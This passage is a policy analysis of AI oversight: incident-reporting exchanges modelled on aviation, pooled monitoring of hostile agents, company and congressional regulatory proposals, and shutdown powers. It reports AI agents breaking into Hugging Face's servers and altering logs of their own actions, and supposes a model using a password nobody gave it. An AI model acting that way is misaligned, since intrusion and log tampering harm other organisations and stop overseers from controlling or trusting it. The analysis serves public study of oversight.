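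The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on methods for testing AI. In one joint exercise, described in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), members tried out shared ways of testing agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. In July 2026 the network published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), and that year it met with companies and civil society groups in Seoul (UK AISI, 2026). Common methods let countries interpret each other's results. But the network cannot compel a developer to do anything, and neither China nor India belongs to it.

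National interests also affect what members bring to the network. NIST (2026) says that CAISI, which tests models by agreement with US developers, will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. Dropping the word "safety" from the name may have helped keep the Trump administration involved.

Technical standards committees turn broad aims into detailed instructions. In 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. European committees are still writing the delayed standards for the AI Act. Rijo reports that a new coalition is taking a proposal on AI agents' identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The coalition has not named its members, so it is unclear whether the banks and hospitals that would have to check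 these identities have any say.

Sector regulators have the legal powers that these groups lack, but each covers only one industry. US banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours, and their technology suppliers must warn affected banks as soon as possible. Since January 2025, EU financial supervisors have been able to oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical to banks and insurers. A bank regulator could therefore learn quickly that an AI agent had disrupted payments, but it would usually have no right to the developer's logs and no routine way to find out whether hospitals had the same problem that week.

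### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake. They told United, which warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA took over the programme in 1976, with funding from the FAA. NASA had technical expertise, no airline to protect and no power to punish pilots.

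The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts read each one and may call the sender for more detail. They then remove names and other identifying facts, issue warnings about urgent dangers, and add reports to a public database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who send them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was accidental, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found another violation by that person in the previous five years.

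**Pooled flight data.** Airlines also contribute recordings from routine flights to a system the FAA and the industry launched in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the system and removes the airlines' identities before analysis. If an airline's aircraft keep setting off ground-proximity warnings near one airport, the airline might blame its pilots. The pooled data can show that every airline gets the same warnings there, which suggests the approach route is at fault.

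The law still requires airlines to report accidents, and a separate federal agency investigates them. Voluntary reports cover the much larger number of near-accidents.

### Would the same system work for AI?

The closest attempt is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. More than 120 organisations belong to the alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members of SAFE would report any AI system that broke into someone else's systems or exposed confidential information, along with certain near misses. They would also have to:

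- notify affected organisations as soon as possible
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate
- explain what they had fixed within 90 days.

The draft covers the July attack much better than California's SB 53 did. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a company must report an intrusion even if its agent believed the target was a simulation. If OpenAI had been a member, its first report would have been due by 24 July, four business days after it linked its agents to the attack.

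A neutral recipient should be the easiest feature of aviation's system to copy. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control the findings. Governments could attend only as observers.

Pooling data would be harder because agents do very different jobs and their logs can contain customers' secrets. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder, but aircraft record much the same measurements on every flight. OpenAI's agents also worked on altering the logs of their own actions, which an aircraft cannot do to its flight recorder.

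Protection from penalty is the part of aviation's reporting system that transfers least well to AI. Pilots report incidents partly because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licences. American AI developers have no licence to lose and face small fines, so a regulator has little to waive. They worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity, and SAFE offers no legal protection from either. Aviation also accepts reports from individual employees, but SAFE relies mainly on organisations, which may prefer to stay silent about something their engineers would report.

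The proposal also needs the companies with the most relevant logs to take part. Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent when the alliance launched in July. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presents open models as the foundation of secure AI, which may not appeal to companies that sell closed ones.

### An exchange for spotting hostile agents

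Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a more specialised body, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which AI developers, cloud companies and other businesses that supply agents would share signs of an attack and coordinate their response. It would be modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, through which companies share information about online scams. If a developer saw an account planning break-ins and a cloud company saw the same customer renting computers to carry them out, they could close the accounts together so that the attacker could not continue with the other supplier.

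Pooling can reduce false alarms as well as missed attacks. In this invented example, three companies serve the same 10 million harmless customers. Each company's monitor flags 80 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of harmless customers, and the monitors make mistakes independently of one another.

| Who must flag the customer? | Attackers caught | Harmless customers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
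| One company, working alone | 80% | 100,000 |
| At least two of the three | 90% | about 3,000 |
| All three | 51% | 10 |

Requiring flags from two of the three companies' monitors catches more attackers than one company can alone, with about 97 per cent fewer false alarms. Real results would be worse, because the monitors would make the same mistakes. All three would flag a professional security tester, for example, and might miss a skilled attacker. The companies also have to recognise that three accounts belong to the same person, who may have used three names or a stolen identity.

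Cheap open models are the biggest gap in what the exchange could cover, because no developer or cloud company can see a model that runs on the attacker's own computers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge this. The exchange would still have been useful against the resold access that attackers relied on in the autumn, and it could have told the owners of stolen accounts what was happening. But a mistaken match could cut a customer off from every major supplier at once, so the exchange would need a quick appeal process and strict limits on the personal data it shared.

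As of May 2026, this was only a proposal, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues asked governments and companies to draw up plans for it. They also recommended studying whether AI could use something like a US electricity programme in which utilities put sensors on their networks and government analysts compare the data with classified intelligence. This would bring in government intelligence, but companies would have to accept closer surveillance of their traffic.

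### Who should run the hub?

Banks, hospitals and electricity companies already have centres that share security warnings within each industry. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a similar centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that the plan concentrates on critical industries that use AI and leaves out the companies that develop frontier models. The paper recommends a centre that also includes those developers, data centre operators and national security agencies. Hersman (2026) argues for an AI "threat fusion center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*.

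CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that the executive branch should act as a clearinghouse that sets priorities and shares guidance, a role that Executive Order 14409 began to establish. Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that the order's clearinghouse is misplaced because government-run exchanges fail to deliver timely and useful information. It also sees the clearinghouse as a way to extend state control over AI.

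This criticism has some support. CISA runs a free, voluntary service that lets companies and agencies exchange technical signs of an attack automatically. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the volume of these signs fell by 93 per cent from 2020 to 2022, after a major contributor stopped taking part. That is a serious failure, but a private exchange could just as easily come to depend too heavily on one member.

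### Why companies and civil society hold back

**Competition law.** US authorities have said for more than two decades that legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information is lawful, so the Internet Governance Project calls it a myth that such sharing breaks antitrust law, though lawyers often worry about it. Warning rivals about a jailbreak is therefore fairly safe, but agreeing with them to delay new models would be much riskier because it limits what customers can buy. Sharing information about the Forum's "capabilities of concern" carries a risk somewhere between the two, since news of a rival's dangerous new ability also reveals its progress. A 2015 law gave companies extra protection when they shared signs of cyberattacks, but Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before reviving it temporarily.

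If an information-sharing exchange keeps attack methods confidential, a hospital outside the group may not learn of a threat to its own systems. The exchange could tell outsiders how to protect themselves without explaining how the attack works.

A company can free-ride by benefiting from others' warnings without contributing any. Suppose that when one of six companies sends a report, it loses 3 units of value and each of the other five gains 1. If all six send one report, each gains 2 overall. A company that sends nothing while the other five share gains 5, but if none share, nobody gains anything. The group can exclude members that never share, but it first has to know that they had something to report.

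Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modeled on FINRA, the body that oversees US stockbrokers. But FINRA is itself overseen by a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without similar oversight, the three competitors would write their own rules and perhaps eventually set them for everyone else.

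**Civil society's resources.** Work on a technical standard can take years. Companies pay their experts to attend, but small charities often can't afford to. Civil society groups can also easily spread their limited resources across separate efforts. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four open letters on AI oversight that appeared between July and October 2026. All four called for independent oversight, but different groups organised them separately and few people signed more than one, which Pielemeier sees as a critical lack of coordination. Only one letter, with 84 signatories, came mainly from people outside the richer countries. Paying for travel and staff time would help, as would a guaranteed vote on the standards committees.

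### Has sharing lasted without a legal duty?

Aviation's voluntary reporting has lasted for half a century, but the law helps to sustain it. The FAA's power to suspend licences makes its promise of leniency valuable, and compulsory accident reports provide a minimum of information even if nobody volunteers any. The nuclear industry's INPO also had the backing of a federal regulator. Neither case shows that companies would keep sharing if no authority could penalise them.

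The evidence from AI covers a much shorter period. The Forum's members say their agreement had produced results after a year, and the network of institutes survived a change of government in Washington. Neither requires members to give up much. Most of the information the developers say they share concerns jailbreaks and outside attackers, and each developer benefits when the others block the same attackers.

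A company has much less to gain from telling competitors or officials about its own failures than from sharing information about threats. Companies will therefore probably keep sharing threat information without a legal duty, as long as the warnings are prompt and useful. They are less likely to keep reporting their own serious mistakes voluntarily, especially when the people affected have no other way to find out.

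## How could promises, law and monitoring be combined?

A government can first ask a company to cooperate, then get stricter only if the company refuses. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed this approach in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. It lets a government use voluntary promises without depending on them, and several current proposals for AI include parts of it.

### Why start gently and keep a severe penalty in reserve?

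Ayres and Braithwaite pictured enforcement as a pyramid. Officials start with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. If persuasion fails, they send a warning, then seek a fine, then a criminal penalty, and at the top they suspend or cancel the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, officials ease off.

Persuasion takes few resources, and many companies will fix a problem once someone points it out. Punishing them for a first mistake may lead them to hide the next one. But a company that doesn't want to cooperate can ignore persuasion unless harsher action might follow.

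The earlier example, in which a delay costs a developer 20 and a suspension costs it 60, also shows how penalties at the top of the pyramid help officials get agreement at the bottom. If officials can only fine the developer 10, the developer is better off refusing the delay. If they can also suspend its model, and there is a one-in-three chance that they would do so if the fine failed, refusing costs an expected 30 (the fine of 10 plus a third of 60), so the developer agrees to the delay. Any chance of suspension above one in six would be enough, and officials would not have to impose either penalty.

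Smaller penalties make the threat of suspension believable. If officials could only suspend a model, they would rarely do it over a late document, because suspension would also hurt the developer's customers, and the developer would know they were unlikely to act.

American AI developers face an incomplete set of escalating penalties. The state frontier laws carry small fines and give regulators no express power to stop a release. The export controls of June 2026 did stop one, but the federal government had not published any milder steps it would take first, and Anthropic's earlier cooperation did not protect it from the controls.

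Escalation also takes time, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only three days after they reached the internet. An AI regulator therefore needs the power to skip the early steps in an emergency. It also needs monitoring and audits to know what is happening inside the company.

### What the companies propose

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that large developers test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models and publish a review that states any disagreement about how serious the risks were. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue, whereas the state laws set fixed maximums.

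Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic therefore suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases, and that a common industry fund could pay them.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The June plan offers several ways to do this. An agency could act if a required report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant catastrophic risk. It could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Under one option, the agency would have to ask a court to impose any of these measures.

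Another option would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but the agency could then do nothing about a danger that the developer and the evaluator had both missed. Anthropic's reporting rule, like the state laws, counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face a month later.

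OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI, the federal body that tests models by agreement with developers, a permanent institution with its own legal powers. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. According to CSIS, OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models in 2023.

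If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. That would prevent a slow agency from holding up the whole industry, but it would also mean that anyone could reduce the number of evaluations by persuading Congress to cut CAISI's budget.

The most useful part of the plan for monitoring is a periodic check by outside assessors certified by CAISI. They would look at a company's monitoring, its internal use of powerful models, and its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. CAISI would receive the results without waiting for a model release.

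OpenAI wants to reach a national law through the states, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Large states would pass similar laws, and Congress would then adopt the common parts and override state laws on the same risks. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI asks every state to adopt a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) describes the strategy as a way around a Congress that cannot pass technology laws, and reports that OpenAI influenced the California and New York laws. The strategy has helped produce binding rules, but it also lets OpenAI shape both the state laws and the federal law that would replace them.

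By September, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, was asking Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* called for the law to require developers to monitor for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards worked. It also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Under the June plan, no public body could enforce such a standard.

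Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. The industry would fund it and share its board with independent directors, and a federal agency would supervise it and could veto its decisions. FARO could compete for AI experts because it would not depend on government pay scales. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had followed its own safety framework and applied suitable tests. Established audit firms would check each developer's procedures once a year, and might later check its models against technical standards.

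Under Google's proposal, a company could respond to the auditor's findings before the report was final, and the report would then go to FARO in confidence. Quick repairs are a good result of an audit, but if the final report left out faults the company had just corrected, FARO could not tell a careful developer from one that fixed faults only when audited. It is also unclear how firm the duty would be, since Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, describes the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

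Tech Policy Press's *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The complaint has some basis, because the plan's test for a frontier model would cover help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not loss of control.

Meta plans to show officials partly trained models. Under a plan like Meta's, officials would have had a better chance than in a review just before release of seeing the research prototype behind the July attack, which OpenAI never meant to release. Of the five companies that Pielemeier and colleagues compare, only Meta explicitly calls for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents. However, they found no mention of outside audits in its plan and little about public reporting, so people outside the government would have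 to trust that the cooperation was working.

### How does the financial model work, and how has it failed?

Google's proposal borrows from US finance, where industry-run regulators have worked under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) since 1934. Thomas, who supports a similar body for AI, describes the biggest of them, FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Firms must join it to trade securities. Industry fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

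FINRA can put a minor rule into effect as soon as it publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months but is still much faster than passing a law. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or ban them permanently. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. This is close to a complete enforcement pyramid, with the industry running the lower levels under government oversight.

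Self-regulation under government supervision has also failed. In 1994, researchers reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The dealers' own regulator had not stopped this, and the SEC later required more public representatives on that regulator's governing board. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud for years from a firm that belonged to the system, after which FINRA created an office for whistleblowers. The SEC missed the fraud too, despite repeated warnings, so a government supervisor does not guarantee that anyone will catch a dishonest member.

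In Thomas's version for AI, Congress would require frontier developers to join the Frontier Model Forum and would create a new agency to supervise it. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test for biological weapons risk, for example, its developer would have to submit further test results before release. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing. All developers would have to run the same tests, so none could get ahead by skipping one.

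Thomas argues that such rules would not keep newcomers out, since frontier models already cost billions of dollars to train. That is probably true of compliance costs, but a newcomer might still object to rules written by a board that included every established developer. The Forum would also depend on a few very large companies for its fees and much of its expertise, whereas FINRA does not depend that heavily on any single broker.

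Other scholars would keep more of the decision with government. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose a licence for each frontier model, based on an independent audit against standards from a neutral agency such as NIST. The audit would count as approved after a set time, as in US merger reviews. They would also tie export controls to the same law, because a president who could still use them freely could ignore the licensing rules.

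Another proposal, which Thomas calls "private governance", would protect companies from some lawsuits if they joined a government-certified private regulator. If the regulator lost its certificate because of one member's failure, every member would lose the protection, so each would have a reason to watch the others. Thomas doubts that this pressure would work in a regulator with few members.

### The two bills in Congress

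The FRONTIER Act combines more of these elements than any company's plan. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty, each of which includes those before it:

- **Any frontier developer**, meaning one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a report at each launch and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
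- **A large developer**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
- **A very large developer**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

The large category would include a start-up that had spent billions but earned too little to face the state laws' fines. However, the department could only raise the thresholds, so it could not easily extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

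The auditor checks whether a developer followed its framework, and the verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it must send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit the findings first. The developer then has 14 days to explain its planned response, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether that response is enough.

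Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate the benefits or the risk. The verifier is also largely immune from lawsuits if a catastrophe happens. This immunity may persuade more firms to become verifiers, but it leaves the threat of losing their licence as their main reason to do the work well.

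The bill's pyramid is weak in the middle. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or withholding a report, but the bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice. The Commerce Department could make some corrections compulsory by regulation. Otherwise, the next step would be an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary of Commerce could use such an order to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Federal officials could not restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. These limits would meet much of the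 Center for American Progress' demand for a temporary power with disclosure and court review.

Developers may resist this level of scrutiny. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft from the same sponsors.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest providers to be able to cut off a user, halt a model's output and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would consider whether to require milder options as well, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Those options matter because a sudden shutdown could harm a hospital or power company that relied on the model.

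After a serious incident, the department could order a company to use these controls and fine it up to $20 million a day if it refused. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

*Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, presents the shutdown duty as good for business because developers that can stop their agents will be able to "ship faster". But CSIS found that a similar duty was among the most controversial parts of California's vetoed SB 1047, and that newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York left it out.

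The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't cover the July attack. The government could have replied that an attack on another company's servers was no longer part of the test.

A separate Senate bill addresses companies' fear of antitrust law. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill's purpose as settling how that law applies when developers share information about the risks of frontier models.

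### Who would check, and who could say no?

| Design | Who writes the rules? | Who audits, and who pays? | Who sees monitoring data? | Who can stop a release? | What appeal exists? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Congress and an agency; developers write their own frameworks | Independent evaluators; a common fund could pay | Evaluators can question the company; the agency gets incident reports | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Fast court review |
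| OpenAI | Congress, with standards from CAISI; developers write their own frameworks | Outside auditors whom the developer hires; CAISI tests models | Certified assessors, who report to CAISI | Only the developer | None needed, as nobody else can block |
| Google | FARO, under a federal agency | Audit firms whom the developer hires | FARO gets confidential audit reports | Not stated | Not stated |
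| Thomas | The Forum, with agency approval | The Forum or outside auditors; members' fees fund the Forum | The Forum, through its audits | The Forum; the agency can sue | As in finance: the Forum, the agency, then a court |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress and the Commerce Department; developers write their own frameworks | Auditors and licensed verifiers whom the developer hires | Verifiers, on request; the department gets their reports | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | A fast hearing, then a court |
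| AI Kill Switch Act | Congress and Homeland Security | Homeland Security checks that a company obeyed an order | Homeland Security, after an incident | Homeland Security, after an incident | Reconsideration, then a court |
| Meta | No new rules proposed | No audit proposed | Officials see partly trained models | Only the developer | None needed, as nobody else can block |

None of these designs gives a public authority a continuous view of a developer's alerts. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because its verifier can ask to see the systems at any time, but the verifier still has to know when to ask.

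The auditor's independence is also uncertain in most of them. The FRONTIER Act bars developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's random assignment would address that problem more directly.

### A warning one week before launch

Suppose a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue is seven days from releasing a model. Its monitoring system raises an alert that the model, while doing routine coding work for staff, read another team's files using a password nobody had given it. Staff confirm the alert the same day. Nobody has been hurt, and no other company is involved. The table shows what would happen under the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's June plan.

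| Day | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The developer's staff know | The developer's staff know |
| 3 | A report to the Commerce Department is due, if the event counts as a loss of control | No report is due, if the duty covers only released models |
| 3 to 6 | The department can order a special assessment by the verifier | CAISI can recommend a delay, if its evaluation is still open and it knows |
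| 7 | The Secretary can stop the launch only if there is an imminent catastrophic risk; otherwise the developer decides | The developer decides |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Unlike the state laws, the bill counts a loss of control as such an incident even if nobody is hurt. But it does not define loss of control, and the company's lawyers could argue that one misused password does not qualify. If they won that argument, the department might not hear about the event before the launch.

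If the company did report it, the verifier could be at work by day 3. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk that day would have to tell the Secretary by day 6, just before the model went on sale. One stolen password would probably not meet that standard, which requires a risk of harm on the same scale as SB 53's. The verifier might decide only that its last favourable report was no longer valid. It would then have seven days to say so, and by the end of that period the model could have been on sale for three days.

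OpenAI's plan requires reports of incidents that involve "deployed models". If that means only released models, the developer could choose not to report the event. CAISI might have finished its evaluation weeks earlier, and the yearly auditor might not find the alert until months later. The notice Lehane proposed in September would not help either, because it applies only when a model gets past another organisation's security.

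If a developer promised in its framework to postpone a launch after any unauthorised access, the FRONTIER Act would make that promise binding, and the bill would let the Attorney General ask a court to enforce it. Monitoring would raise the alert, and the law would hold the company to the response it had chosen in advance. This arrangement fails if the framework is vague or if the government does not learn of the alert within the week.

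Legislators could close this gap with a short automatic pause. A developer that confirmed unauthorised access by a model due for release would have 24 hours to tell the verifier and the department. The launch would then wait until the verifier had reviewed the event, or for five days if nobody objected. A five-day pause would cost the developer in the earlier illustration, which has $10 billion in revenue, roughly $14 million in sales. That loss would be noticeable if the alarm were false, but small compared with a repeat of what happened in July.

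### What did the November elections change?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to bring hearings and subpoenas. The news publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, although AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local contests.

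The two existing bills reached the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and neither had become law by early December. If they don't pass before this Congress ends in January, they will expire and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for that bill, and this bipartisan support should help a new version survive the change of control.

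A federal law will need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both houses required to override his veto. The administration has mainly asked Congress to override state AI laws. In April, Thomas expected this to lead to a bargain in which safety advocates would accept one national standard and the industry would accept enforceable rules.

The election strengthened the Democrats' side of that bargain. If the talks fail, the laws in California, New York and Illinois stay in force, so Democrats can refuse any weaker federal law. Anthropic similarly opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strictest measures in its own plan. Trahan's November outline would let states keep stricter rules, which suits the new majority but gives Trump little reason to sign.
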